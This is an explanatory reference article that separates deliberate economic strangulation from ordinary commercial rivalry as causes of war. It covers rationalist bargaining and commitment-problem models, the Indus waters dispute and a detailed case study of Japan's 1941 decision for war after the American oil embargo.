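# Economic strangulation and commercial rivalry as causes of war

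## What counts as economic strangulation, and what is only commercial rivalry

In December 1941 Japan attacked the United States, a few months after losing its American oil. When the United States overtook Britain as the world's leading economic power, Britain adjusted without going to war over it, though it too stood to lose wealth and standing to a foreign power. Scholars of international relations have long argued about whether commerce makes states more or less peaceful. The question is hard to settle partly because "economic threat" can mean a closed oil terminal, a lost export market or a neighbour that grows faster.

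Economic strangulation here means one state deliberately cutting another off from goods, money or markets that it needs to function or defend itself and cannot soon replace, for example by blockading its only port. Commercial rivalry is competition for markets, industries and wealth in which one state loses share because another sells, builds or invents more. If a foreign shipyard wins customers with cheaper ships, that is rivalry, even if the town around the yard that lost them never recovers.

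Officials have drawn much the same line. In January 1975, with oil prices high after the Arab embargo of 1973, an interviewer asked the American Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, whether he had considered military action. He called it a very dangerous course but would not exclude it. He distinguished using force in a dispute over price from using it against "some actual strangulation of the industrialized world", according to JTA's *Kissinger Does Not Rule out Military Action if Mideast Oil Prices Strangle* (1975). President Gerald Ford backed him, saying that "strangulation is the key word" (The Press, *Ford backs Kissinger*, 1975). Kissinger then stressed that he did not regard the situation at the time as such an emergency, according to JTA's *White House Says Kissinger Reflected Ford’s Views That U.S. Would Consider Force*.

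The same idea appears in nuclear planning. In *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan* (2002), the Italian physicists Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini reported a conversation with General Khalid Kidwai, who directed the army division that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Kidwai said Pakistan would use them only if its existence as a state was at stake. He named four ways India could threaten that existence: conquering much of the country's territory, destroying much of its land or air forces, destabilising it from within, or "economic strangling", for example by a naval blockade or by stopping the Indus river. When the physicists asked whether these conditions were too broad and vague, he replied that rational leaders on both sides would stay well clear of them, which did not make the conditions any more precise.

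### Survival, rank and prosperity

Kidwai's list comes close to defining a survival-level threat, which is one that leaders believe would destroy the state's independence, its regime or its ability to defend itself if they did not act. Most economic losses fall far short of this.

Economic displacement is the loss of relative economic position that follows when a rival grows much faster. A country can be displaced even as it grows richer. If two economies both start at 100, and for ten years one grows at 7 percent a year and the other at 1 percent, they end at about 197 and 110. The slower country is a tenth richer than it was, but it has gone from equality to little more than half its rival's size. A leading power can also become poorer in a recession and still remain the leader.

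These losses overlap. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) discusses Dale Copeland's book *Economic Interdependence and War*, a study of great-power conflict from 1790 to 1991. One reviewer, Richard Maass, pointed out that economic trends matter in Copeland's cases because of their military implications, and that leaders could find major war preferable to losing great-power status. Another, Benjamin Fordham, described Japanese leaders in 1941 who valued that status so highly that they chose a war many of them expected to lose. Strictly defined, theirs was a fear of losing rank, but they seem to have treated it as something close to a fear of extinction. It is therefore worth asking in every case which fear was at work.

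### Four questions to ask of a loss

This reference uses four questions to distinguish economic strangulation from commercial rivalry: is the loss imposed, is it vital, does it come faster than the state can adapt, and could war undo it? The questions were devised for this reference and are not an established test.

When a foreign government decides to impose an economic loss, it can reverse that decision, so the victim has someone to threaten or buy off. The decision is also evidence about intentions, since a government that has cut off supplies once may do so again and demand more. When customers gradually switch to a better producer, there is no decision to reverse. Tariffs are among the many cases in between, because a government imposes them, but often to help its own firms and without meaning to threaten anyone's security.

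Whether a good is vital depends less on its price than on what stops without it. A country that loses a large textile industry can still feed its people and move its army, but without diesel it may be unable to do either, even if diesel made up only 2 percent of its spending. National income is a poor guide to which goods are vital because it values goods at their prices, and vital goods are often cheap until they become scarce.

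Speed matters because states that have time adapt by rationing, finding other suppliers, building refineries and retraining workers. The useful comparison is between how long the stocks last and how long it takes to replace them. A state whose reserves are shrinking also grows weaker each month, so if it is going to fight at all, it has a reason to fight soon.

Even desperate leaders may see that war would not recover what they have lost. An army can seize an oilfield or reopen a strait, but it cannot easily capture another country's engineering skill or make foreigners buy worse goods. Displacement could still be a motive for war, because a state could try to wreck its rival's economy. A preventive war, which a state begins now because it expects to be weaker later, can serve its purpose without recovering anything.

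The answers cannot simply be added up. Even when a loss is imposed, vital and sudden, a country seems more likely to surrender or endure it than to attack if no army could reverse the loss.

Now imagine a country with a national income of 100, which falls to 90. The table gives three ways this could happen.

| | Pipeline closed | Fuel price tripled | Exports outcompeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | A neighbour shuts the pipeline that carries nearly all the country's fuel | The neighbour keeps pumping, but the fuel bill rises from 5 to 15 | Foreign producers take the country's textile customers over twelve years |
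| Imposed? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vital? | Yes: the army and the harvest depend on it | The fuel is vital, but it still arrives | No |
| Faster than adaptation? | Yes: stocks last four months, a new import terminal takes two years | Partly: the bill rises at once, while saving fuel takes time | No |
| Could war undo it? | Perhaps: the pumping station is just over the border | Perhaps, at a cost out of proportion to the loss | No |

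National income falls by the same 10 percent in all three cases, but only the closed pipeline is strangulation. The lost textile trade is rivalry. The tripled price is what Kissinger called a dispute over price, though it would become strangulation if the neighbour kept raising it until the country could no longer pay. If the country with the closed pipeline had three years of fuel in storage, it would have time to build its terminal, and the case for war would mostly disappear.

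### Why war over wealth is a puzzle

Even the closed pipeline does not explain a war, because war destroys wealth and both governments know this beforehand. They should therefore prefer a bargain that gives each roughly what it could expect from fighting and spares both the losses. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made the failure to reach such a bargain the central problem for anyone who thinks sensible leaders sometimes choose war.

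His illustration has two states dividing $100. If they go to war, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20). Any split that gives each state more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. More generally, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of what is at stake, both prefer to war any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. That range exists as long as war costs something.

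The result depends on three assumptions. The states must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Leaders must not enjoy gambling for its own sake. And the thing in dispute must be divisible, or one side must be able to compensate the other with money. Economic disputes meet this last condition unusually well, since oil can be divided by the barrel and access to a market can be widened or narrowed. Territory has been bought too. Fearon mentions the American purchases of Louisiana and Alaska, and notes that in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war.

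A state's need for oil explains why it was willing to fight, but not why the two sides failed to reach a deal about oil.

A deal can be harder to reach when survival is at stake, because the costs of war in Fearon's model are relative to the stakes. If war costs each side $20 and the prize rises from $100 to $1,000, the bargaining range is still $40 wide, but it shrinks from 40 percent of the prize to 4 percent. If both sides are also a little too confident, and each puts its chance of winning at 60 percent, each wants at least $40 of the $100 prize, and a deal is easy. With the $1,000 prize, each wants at least $580, and no division can satisfy both. An error of judgment that does no harm in a trade dispute can therefore lead to war when leaders think the state itself is at stake.

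Fearon thought two explanations of failed bargaining held up best. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it in the hope of better terms. The second is a commitment problem, in which a peaceful bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later. For example, the neighbour that reopens the pipeline today in return for a concession could close it again next year.

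### Trade as a restraint and as a weakness

Snyder (2015), in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, finds considerable evidence for two opposed views of whether trading with a potential enemy makes war more likely. Liberals hold that trade promotes peace because it makes war costlier. Realists hold that interdependence makes states vulnerable, and that they may try to escape this by seizing the resources and markets they need.

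Copeland's book gives a numerical example that fits both the liberal and the realist claims about trade. A state has a national product of 100 without trade and 110 with it. If trade then stops, the product falls to 85, because the economy has specialised and can no longer make everything it needs. Liberals see a state at 110 that has a great deal to lose by fighting its partner, while realists see one whose partner can now push it 15 below where it would have been had it never traded. Copeland argues that the outcome depends on trade expectations, meaning what leaders believe about their future access to foreign goods, markets and investment.

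Patrick Shea, another reviewer in McAllister and colleagues, asked why the example stops at 85, since the economy can de-specialise and climb back to 100 given time. This is a good objection, and it shows how much the realist claim depends on how quickly the economy recovers. Leaders who expected three bad years and then a recovery would have little reason to risk war, unless the state might not last the three years.

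The liberal claim has weak points too. If trade makes one state reluctant to fight, its opponent may press harder, so trade could raise or lower the chance of war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, list this among the standard criticisms, along with the argument that peace depends less on the volume of trade than on trade policy and the domestic interests it serves. Fordham added that liberal reasoning can produce conflict, as when a state intervenes against a third party that endangers a valuable trading relationship.

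The Cato Institute's *Economic Interdependence and War* summarises the view of some realists that the "low politics" of commerce rarely drives the "high politics" of war and peace. That view is hard to test by studying wars alone. Fordham criticised Copeland's evidence for covering only crises, wars and the periods leading up to them, and leaving out calm relationships such as the Anglo-American one after the Venezuelan boundary crisis of 1895–96. A historian who reads only the files of countries that fought may find economic fear in all of them, and still not know how often the same fear did not lead to war.

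### Threats as leaders see them

Leaders act on what they believe, and they may see a threat to their country's survival where an outsider sees a manageable problem. The dispute over the Indus shows how far these views can differ. A 1960 treaty gives Pakistan the waters of the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, all of which reach it through India. India suspended its participation in 2025, after an attack in Indian-administered Kashmir killed 26 people. Pakistan's National Security Committee responded that it would treat any diversion of Pakistan's share as an act of war, and the foreign minister repeated this position in June (AP, 2026). The prime minister took it to the UN General Assembly in September (Global Issues, *Pakistan's Sharif warns any diversion of Indus waters*, 2026). However, India would need to do a good deal of engineering before it could cause a drought in Pakistan.

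India's water minister has promised that "not a single drop of water" will flow into Pakistan in the coming years. *Pakistan says Indian 'attempt' to curtail water flow threatens peace* (Sajid, 2026) reports that the Indus feeds 80 percent of Pakistan's irrigated farming. Such a loss would plainly be imposed on Pakistan and would deprive it of something vital. But India cannot divert the rivers completely with its existing works, according to unnamed experts cited in Indian Defense News' *Pakistan Warns of 'Act of War' Over India's Indus Water Strategy* (2026), which is weak evidence for an important point. If the experts are right, an outsider would say that Pakistan has years to adapt or negotiate. A Pakistani general might answer that India has already invited tenders for a tunnel to carry water out of the Chenab, and that Pakistan should object before it opens.

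Public warnings are also poor evidence of what leaders believe. A government that hopes to deter its neighbour has good reason to call a threat mortal whether or not it thinks so, which is Fearon's point about misrepresentation. For older cases, historians can compare the speeches with the minutes of the meetings where ministers decided, but nobody outside Islamabad can do that yet for the Indus.

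## Japan in 1941: a cut-off that led to war

Between April and December 1941, Japan's ministers and military chiefs held 56 meetings that bore on war with the United States. The minutes survive, and Nobutaka Ike published an English translation of the conference records in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967). The men at those meetings knew roughly how much oil Japan had and doubted that it could win a long war, but they chose war anyway. Historians still dispute whether they did so because the United States was strangling Japan's economy or because it was blocking Japan from gaining an empire.

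### From the war in China to Pearl Harbor

Japan's army had feared a blockade since 1918. In the ChinaTalk interview *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, the historian Michael Barnhart says Japanese officers studied Germany's defeat in the First World War and concluded that Germany had the best soldiers but lost because its economy depended on imports that the British navy blocked. Japan was even more exposed. It bought about 90 percent of its petroleum abroad, mostly from the United States, which the Japanese navy regarded as its main enemy. The army wanted an empire that contained whatever Japan lacked. It seized Manchuria in 1931, and in July 1937 a clash at the Marco Polo Bridge grew into full-scale war with China. Barnhart thinks that war was exactly the wrong thing for a country seeking self-sufficiency, since it used up the stocks Japan already had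 and antagonised its suppliers.

The United States tightened its restrictions on Japan slowly. In July 1938 it began a "moral embargo" on aviation products, a request to firms rather than a law. In December 1939 it stopped supplying plants and technical information for making high-quality aviation fuel, according to Lehmann (2009), in *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer*. Its 1911 commercial treaty with Japan lapsed in January 1940. That July President Franklin Roosevelt banned sales to Japan of high-octane aviation petrol and some grades of scrap metal. He extended the ban to all scrap iron in September and to iron ore, steel, copper and other metals over the winter. Record (2009), in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, a study for the US Army War College, considers these measures severe punishment even before the oil stopped. Japan had signed the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy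 in September 1940, and many in Washington now saw Japan as part of Hitler's war.

The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, had the only other oil within convenient reach. Japan tried to buy more of it, but the talks collapsed on 18 June 1941. Four days later Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and Japan's leaders argued for over a week about whether to attack Russia too, move south, or come to terms with Washington. On 2 July an Imperial Conference, which ratified major decisions in the Emperor's presence, chose the south. Japan would take bases in southern Indochina, a French colony, even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States, but would continue talks with Washington. The US Army historian Louis Morton remarked that Japan was trying to sit on the fence and advance south at once (Morton, *Japan's Decision for War*, an essay with the same title as Ike's volume).

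Japanese troops entered southern Indochina in the last week of July. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, and the British and Dutch governments followed. Lehmann reports that no oil left the United States or the Indies for Japan after 5 August.

Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe proposed a meeting with Roosevelt on 6 August. The Americans replied that the two governments must settle their differences first, which confirmed the army's view that Washington would never yield. On 6 September another Imperial Conference resolved that Japan would fight unless negotiations lifted the embargo, and set a deadline in October. According to JACAR, a Japanese archive of historical documents, the foreign minister, Teijiro Toyoda, still thought an agreement was possible when five ministers met on 12 October. Konoe resigned that month, and his war minister, General Hideki Tojo, replaced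 him.

On 5 November an Imperial Conference approved two last offers, the second to be made if the first failed (JACAR). Japan wanted the United States to stay out of its war in China, restore trade, supply oil and help it obtain the resources of the Indies. In return it would make no armed advance beyond Indochina. Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied on 26 November with a note demanding that Japan withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina. According to JACAR's *The 8th Imperial Conference*, the Japanese government saw no further hope of a breakthrough and formally decided on war on 1 December (text in University of Virginia Law Library, *Decision Following the Imperial Conference, December 1, 1941*). Six days later Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. The navy aimed to keep that fleet out of the way for about six months while Japan conquered Southeast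 Asia.

### Did Roosevelt mean to stop all the oil?

Roosevelt's order required Japanese buyers to obtain an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to release the dollars, but it did not mention an oil embargo. In Record's account, the president meant to keep some oil flowing. He told his interior secretary that he would have a noose around Japan's neck and "give it a jerk now and then". He had said in October 1940 that a complete shut-off would drive Japan to attack the Indies, and he repeated this within days of the freeze. But Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau at the Treasury wanted harsher sanctions, and their departments approved nothing. Record says Roosevelt discovered this after he returned from meeting Winston Churchill in August, and did not overrule them. Perhaps he thought a reversal would look like a retreat, or needed the hardliners'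 support for his policy in Europe.

Lehmann argues that the embargo was deliberate. Roosevelt ordered the under-secretary of state, Sumner Welles, to revoke every existing licence for oil exports to Japan. Welles then told the officials who handled new applications, many of whom favoured economic warfare, to do nothing for "a week or so". On this reading, Roosevelt left the embargo unannounced to delay Japan's reaction, so that Japan's reserves would shrink while American forces grew. Lehmann's best evidence is a message Churchill sent on 11 August, during his meeting with Roosevelt. Churchill wrote that the president hoped to gain about thirty days by negotiating and would meanwhile keep the economic measures "in full force".

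Lehmann also lists other explanations. Waldo Heinrichs thought the embargo was meant to protect the Soviet Union by turning Japan south, but Lehmann answers that Roosevelt acted only after Japan had chosen to go south. Scott Sagan thought that once the embargo had begun, for whatever reason, Roosevelt feared domestic opinion too much to abandon it.

Churchill's message makes it hard to believe that Roosevelt was unaware of the pressure on Japan. It does not prove that he knew the oil had stopped, since "in full force" could describe a freeze that he still expected to let some tankers through. His intention in July therefore remains uncertain. By September he knew that the oil had stopped, and he chose to leave the embargo in place. Importers in Tokyo whose applications went unanswered could not tell whether the cause was American policy or obstruction by officials.

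The freeze was so effective because Japan was already short of dollars. Lehmann cites Edward Miller's *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007) for this slower financial squeeze. The American government ended loans to Japan in 1932 and later limited imports of Japanese cotton goods. Japan ran a trade deficit with the United States every year from 1932 and had to keep finding gold and silver to cover it. Once the American government controlled Japan's remaining dollars, it could stop a purchase without forbidding the sale. Together with the British and Dutch measures, the freeze cut off between half and three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade.

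Few in Washington expected the cut-off to end in an attack. Barnhart describes a consensus in the State Department that Japan was weaker than it looked and would never risk such a ruinous war. Acheson thought "no rational Japanese" could expect anything from it but disaster. Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, disagreed. He warned in early November that Japan might make a do-or-die attempt to become immune to embargoes, even at the risk of national suicide.

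### How long the oil would last

Record writes that the embargo deprived Japan of 80 percent of its oil requirements, but his more detailed figures give 68 to 72 percent. Japan imported 90 percent of its oil, and 75 to 80 percent of those imports were American. But because the Dutch and British joined the embargo, Japan lost nearly all of its imports. American deliveries of crude and fuel oil had already fallen from 21.2 million barrels in 1938 to 11.5 million in 1940, by Lehmann's count.

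Foreigners could only guess how much oil Japan had stored. On 27 June 1941 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported two estimates of the national stock, according to a naval history blog (Warshipsresearch's *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024)). A Dutch source put it at 6 million tons but said this might be too low. A British estimate from the previous December was 10.8 million, which the attaché thought was closer to the truth. He estimated that the navy held at least 3.33 million tons. Japan was using about 5 million tons of crude oil and 0.94 million tons of gasoline a year.

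If the gasoline was in addition to the crude, Japan used 5.94 million tons a year. It produced about a tenth of that, so without imports its reserve would shrink by about 5.35 million tons a year. The table shows how long each stock would last at that rate, and how long it would last if war raised consumption by half, an increase assumed for illustration.

| | Stock of 6 million tons | Stock of 10.8 million tons |
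|---|---|---|
| Peacetime use | about 13 months | about 24 months |
| Wartime use, half as much again | about 9 months | about 16 months |

Record puts Japan's fuel stockpile at 18 to 24 months of normal consumption, and substantially less with major operations in Southeast Asia. Japanese leaders' estimates varied. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the Emperor that the fleet could fight for a year and a half, according to Morton. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's Planning Board, said on 6 September that the stockpile would run out by June or July 1942, even with strict control of civilian use. Two months later Tojo said that the military would have no fuel left in two years.

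They may have been counting different things, and Suzuki was pressing for a decision. Still, the two later dates are fairly close to the ends of the attaché's range. At the peacetime rate of use, the smaller stock would have run out in about August 1942 and the larger one in the summer of 1943.

The navy could not wait until its tanks were nearly empty, because it needed fuel to fight its way to the Indies and to keep operating until the captured wells produced again. Russett (1972), in *No Clear and Present Danger*, thought that restoring production might take many months. If conquest and repairs took a year at the wartime rate in the table, Japan would have to begin with about 8.3 million tons. If it held 10.8 million when the last shipments left, it would have fallen below that level in late January 1942. If it held only 6 million, it was already below it. This simplified calculation shows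 why uncertainty about the stock made delay frightening. At the peacetime rate, Japan would have used between 17 and 30 percent of its reserve in the four months between the last shipments and Pearl Harbor.

Fuel shaped the timetable. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a Japanese account written after the war, attributes the September deadline to Japan's need to prepare quickly if it was to begin a war with enough fuel oil in stock.

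Japan's navy faced a second deadline because of American shipbuilding. In July 1940 Congress had ordered a 70 percent increase in naval tonnage. Japan's fleet was 70 percent the size of the American one in late 1941, and its planners expected that figure to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. Japan was ahead in the Pacific, where it had ten aircraft carriers to America's three. This gave Japan a classic motive for preventive war, which restoring the oil would not have removed. Yet Japan's leaders had known about the American building programme for a year without setting a date for war, and they set one within six weeks of the freeze.

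### What the leaders said about the odds

Before the conference of 6 September, the war and navy ministries prepared written answers to questions the Emperor might ask. One was how Japan would end a war with Britain and the United States. The officials replied that the war would be long and an American surrender close to impossible, but they hoped that Japanese victories in the south, or the fall of Britain, would change American public opinion. Nagano said it was natural not to know what would happen in five years' time.

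Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet and had conceived the Pearl Harbor attack, spoke more bluntly outside the conference room. In autumn 1940 he predicted that Tokyo would burn to the ground three times. He told Konoe that he could run wild for six months or perhaps a year, but had no confidence in a second or third year. About two months before the attack he warned that Japan must not start a war "with so little chance of success". Russett notes that the strategists themselves calculated America's war potential to be seven or eight times greater than Japan's.

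The leaders were just as gloomy about peace. Suzuki told the September conference that the empire's power was declining day by day. Tojo feared that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it "just sat tight". The officials who drafted the September answers argued that concessions would bring only a temporary peace, because the United States would use the time to arm and then demand more.

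After the freeze, Nagano advised the Emperor to drop the alliance with Germany and reach agreement with Washington, because he doubted that the navy could win before its oil ran out. By September he had changed his position, although he thought the United States hardly any weaker than before. He said that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted, and must therefore fight.

Sagan, whom Record quotes, called Japan's deliberations "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives" and thought the decision rational by the usual academic standard. But the deliberations had large gaps. The army had not assessed the United States as an enemy and left that to the navy. Russett adds that nobody worked out what might persuade the Americans to negotiate, or how a surprise attack would affect their willingness to fight on.

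### Survival or empire

Record concludes that by the autumn Japan had to choose between economic suffocation and giving up its empire on the Asian mainland. Japan is a clear example of economic strangulation leading to war if it fought over the loss of oil, but if it fought to keep its empire, the embargo may only have determined when a war of conquest would widen.

The timing is evidence against the view that the oil cut-off caused the war. Japan had accepted the risk of war with the United States on 2 July, more than three weeks before Roosevelt froze Japanese assets. Russett reports that the army and navy staffs had agreed in the spring that military action in the region would mean fighting the Americans. Roosevelt's order was a response to Japan's advance and can hardly have caused it.

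But accepting a risk of war did not mean that Japan had decided to fight one. According to the postwar *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, the navy in March 1941 had only an extremely rough study of a full-scale war against Britain and the United States. The bases in Indochina were meant to frighten the Dutch into an agreement on oil, and the American embargo completely surprised the government and the high command. The two services compared four possible routes to the Indies only after the embargo, and in mid-August they settled on simultaneous attacks on the Philippines and Malaya.

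After the war, Japanese officers had an obvious reason to say that the Americans had forced them into it, and Morton's similar account relies partly on theirs. The dates of the planning are better evidence than the claims of surprise. Yamamoto had been working on the Pearl Harbor attack plan since January, but the planners who compared the four routes in August left it out of their calculations. Japan had already chosen a policy that might lead to war, and it began planning to start one after the oil stopped. Earlier American bans on metals and the fear of an oil ban had strengthened the case for advancing south.

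Russett makes a different objection, in a book that questions whether the United States needed to enter the Second World War. He argues that Japan's leaders were fighting to keep the position in China that they had spent years winning. The Americans had offered to restore the oil supply if Japan left China and Indochina. No one was proposing to end Japan's independence. Record himself points out that Japan prospered after the war as an American ally, without an empire.

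Japan's leaders in 1941 did not clearly separate the two losses. Shigenori Togo, Tojo's foreign minister and a moderate, regarded surrendering Japan's position in the Far East as equivalent to national suicide. Yoshimichi Hara, who presided over the Emperor's Privy Council, said that giving in would forfeit everything Japan had won in its wars with China and Russia since the 1890s. He added that the country's existence was in danger. As Fordham read them, these men were confusing rank with survival, and they may have been. Their statements are good evidence that they feared for Japan's survival, but do little to show that the fear was justified.

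Japan's leaders also had a reason other than pride to refuse to withdraw from China. If they had withdrawn, Japan would again have depended for oil on the United States, which had just cut it off and was growing stronger. Washington could then have cut off the oil a second time and demanded that Japan give up Manchuria, then Korea. This is a commitment problem, because no American promise made in 1941 could bind the United States in 1943, when its fleet would be twice the size of Japan's.

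A smaller bargain might have avoided much of that danger. Japan's ambassador in Washington, Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura, proposed restoring the position of early July, with Japan out of southern Indochina and the oil flowing again. The American service chiefs, George Marshall and Harold Stark, liked the idea because it would give them time to strengthen their defences. Record thinks the United States should have tried a deal like this, since it had never been prepared to fight for China. But Tokyo might not have kept such an agreement, because its navy feared giving the Americans time to arm.

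Without oil the fleet could not have fought for long, so the embargo threatened Japan's survival as long as Japan refused to leave China. Japan's leaders could have ended the threat by giving up conquests, most of them less than five years old.

That refusal had domestic causes. Under Japan's constitution the armed forces controlled defence policy, and Barnhart says that even the prime minister had no say in it. In the 1930s nationalists plotted several coups and murdered a series of politicians they thought too conciliatory towards foreigners. Six of the eight principal members of the 1941 conferences were serving officers, and Tojo's promotion raised the number to seven. Tojo feared that a concession on China would set off a revolt in the army. When Konoe resigned, Tojo wanted a prince of the imperial family to succeed him, because only a royal premier might be able to make the army accept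 a compromise. Different leaders with the same oil supply might have accepted the American terms, or at least bargained over them for longer.

The murders had made compromise dangerous for anyone who proposed it, but some leaders still wanted a settlement. Konoe and Toyoda looked for one until October, and Russett believes the navy might have been willing to abandon the China campaign. Even Tojo's cabinet was still seeking a way out when it took office.

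Barnhart describes a struggle between two factions in the Japanese army. Officers of one, the Imperial Way, assassinated the leader of the other, which Barnhart calls the Total War Faction, yet the Total War Faction largely controlled the army by the mid-1930s. Its members cared above all about self-sufficiency and had opposed fighting China and the Soviet Union. The army was therefore largely under men who had spent years preparing for a cut-off and were unlikely to treat one as a bargaining move.

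The objection is partly right, because lack of oil does not by itself explain why a government goes to war, and some of what Tojo feared came from his own army rather than the Americans. But oil still mattered, since the same officers had fought in China for four years without deciding to fight the United States, which sold them their fuel.

### The four questions applied

Three governments imposed the cut-off within days of each other and could have reversed it, even if American officials carried the embargo further than Roosevelt first intended. But they set conditions for reversing it, which makes the Japanese case different from one in which a neighbour closes a pipeline without offering terms.

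Oil was vital to the navy, and so to any defence of Japan or its empire. The civilian economy could have struggled on with less oil. Tojo accepted that the Japanese could endure austerity and asked only for how long.

Japan could not have adapted before its oil stocks ran out. It had tried for years to make oil from coal, as Germany did successfully, but Lehmann shows that it depended on foreign equipment, which Germany stopped supplying in 1939 and the United States withheld soon afterwards. American investigators concluded after the war that the synthetic oil industry had consumed more than it contributed. Stockpiling was also a form of adaptation. It gave the government a year or two, but the government did not use that time to withdraw from China.

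Japan's leaders were partly right in believing that war could replace the oil Japan had lost. The Dutch East Indies produced only 3 percent of the world's oil, compared with 63 percent for the United States, but that was enough to meet Japan's import needs, and an army could capture the oil fields.

Japan could have taken the Indies without attacking American territory. Record thinks Roosevelt would have found it extremely hard to persuade Congress to go to war over British and Dutch colonies. Russett thinks the Japanese were right to assume that the Americans would fight, and notes that Roosevelt privately promised Britain armed support in early December. In any case, Japan's admirals were unwilling to leave the Philippines and an intact American fleet on the flank of their route to the oil.

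Japan captured the oilfields but could not keep the sea lanes open to ship the oil home. Lehmann writes that by 1943 fuel shortages were already limiting how far many Japanese forces could operate.

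## Two fears that can lead to war: being cut off and being outgrown

Japan's leaders were afraid in 1941 because their navy was burning oil it had no way to replace and American shipyards were building a fleet that Japan could not match. A state can have one of these fears without the other, and political scientists have built a separate model of each. The models make different predictions about which state is likely to attack.

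Explanations based on these two fears both start from Fearon's puzzle of why states fail to reach a bargain they would all prefer to war, and both answer that the states face a commitment problem. A declining state fears that its rival will grow stronger and then exploit that strength, while a dependent state fears that a stronger one will keep exploiting the power it already has. A promise of restraint would be worth little in either case, because no court or police force could make a great power keep it.

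### Why a declining state might attack

Fearon argued that a declining state's motive for preventive war does not depend on suspicion or error. In his model, each state knows the other's aims perfectly, and those aims never change. Both would like the rising state to guarantee that it will not use its future power to demand more. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know that the guarantee would not bind the rising state once it was dominant.

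Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war in the first period gets both prizes. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 0.3 chance in the second. It makes an offer in each period, and the rising state can accept or fight.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 of two prizes, or 1.4, less its war costs. If it waits, it gets at most all of the first prize. In the second period, its rival could expect 0.7 from a war, less its own costs, and won't accept a smaller share. The declining state therefore keeps 0.3 plus the amount its rival saves by not fighting. Waiting is worth at most 1.3 plus the rival's war costs, so the declining state does better by attacking if the two sides' combined costs are below 0.1.

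The rising state would concede more to prevent the attack, but it has already given up all of the first period's prize. Beyond that, it could only promise to take less in the second period than its strength would allow, and it would have every reason to break that promise.

If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.5, it never fights. The rising state can expect 0.3 of two prizes, or 0.6, if it fights at once, and 0.5 if it waits, less its war costs in either case. A concession of 0.1 from the first prize is therefore enough to keep the rising state peaceful. The declining state then keeps 0.9 now and 0.5 later, plus its rival's war costs. This is more than it could expect from fighting at once, which is 1.4 less its own war costs, however small those costs are.

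Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general rule behind results like these. Let *M*<sub>R</sub> and *M*<sub>D</sub> be what the rising and declining states could each secure by fighting, *B* the value of everything still to be divided, and δ the weight leaders give to the next period compared with this one. Bargaining breaks down if

δ*M*<sub>R</sub>(next) − *M*<sub>R</sub>(now) > *B* − [*M*<sub>R</sub>(now) + *M*<sub>D</sub>(now)]

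The left side is how much more the rising state will be able to secure if it waits. The right side is the surplus left after each state gets what it could take by force. In the example, δ is 1 and the surplus is the combined cost of war. The rising state could secure 0.6 by fighting now and 0.7 by fighting later, minus its costs each time, so the shift is 0.1.

The result also depends on which state makes the offers. If the rising state made them, in the second period it would offer the declining state only what that state could get by fighting, which is 0.3 minus its war costs. The declining state would then attack in the first period unless its war costs exceeded 0.4, and the rising state's costs would not matter. A country that expects to lose its bargaining power along with its military strength has more reason to fight early.

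### How fast the decline has to be

With only two periods, the declining state is weak for just one, so a large concession today can make up for much of what it will lose. Powell's version has no last period. War destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, and very patient leaders fight if the drop in their chance of winning, multiplied by (1 − *d*), is greater than *d*. A drop of 0.2 never led to war in the example above, but here it does if war would destroy less than a sixth of what is at stake.

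The drop has to come suddenly, however. In the earlier example, two equal economies grow at 7 percent and 1 percent a year. On the crude assumption that each country's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined output, the slower country's chance falls from 50 to 36 percent over ten years. If that happened overnight, patient leaders would fight if the war destroyed less than about 12 percent of what was at stake. Spread over ten years, the loss is about 1.4 points a year, and they would fight only if the war destroyed less than about 1.4 percent. Each year the declining country can accept a slightly worse bargain and still do better than it would by fighting.

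Monteiro and Debs write that economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive war are "exceedingly rare", which seriously limits the theory. Fearon, however, thought preventive motives were common, and quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Both could be right, since a military balance can change much faster than an economy, for instance when a rival completes a fleet or an ally changes sides. If so, a rival's economic growth gives leaders a general reason to worry, but it takes a faster change to give them a reason to attack now.

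A concession can shift the balance of power quickly. Powell's examples of territory that carries military power with it are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. He shows that states can keep making small concessions without a war as long as each one shifts the balance only slightly. A single concession that shifts it a great deal, such as a mountain pass, is more dangerous. If war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, a concession risks war only if it raises the other side's chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points. Giving up an oilfield that a navy depended on might have the same effect.

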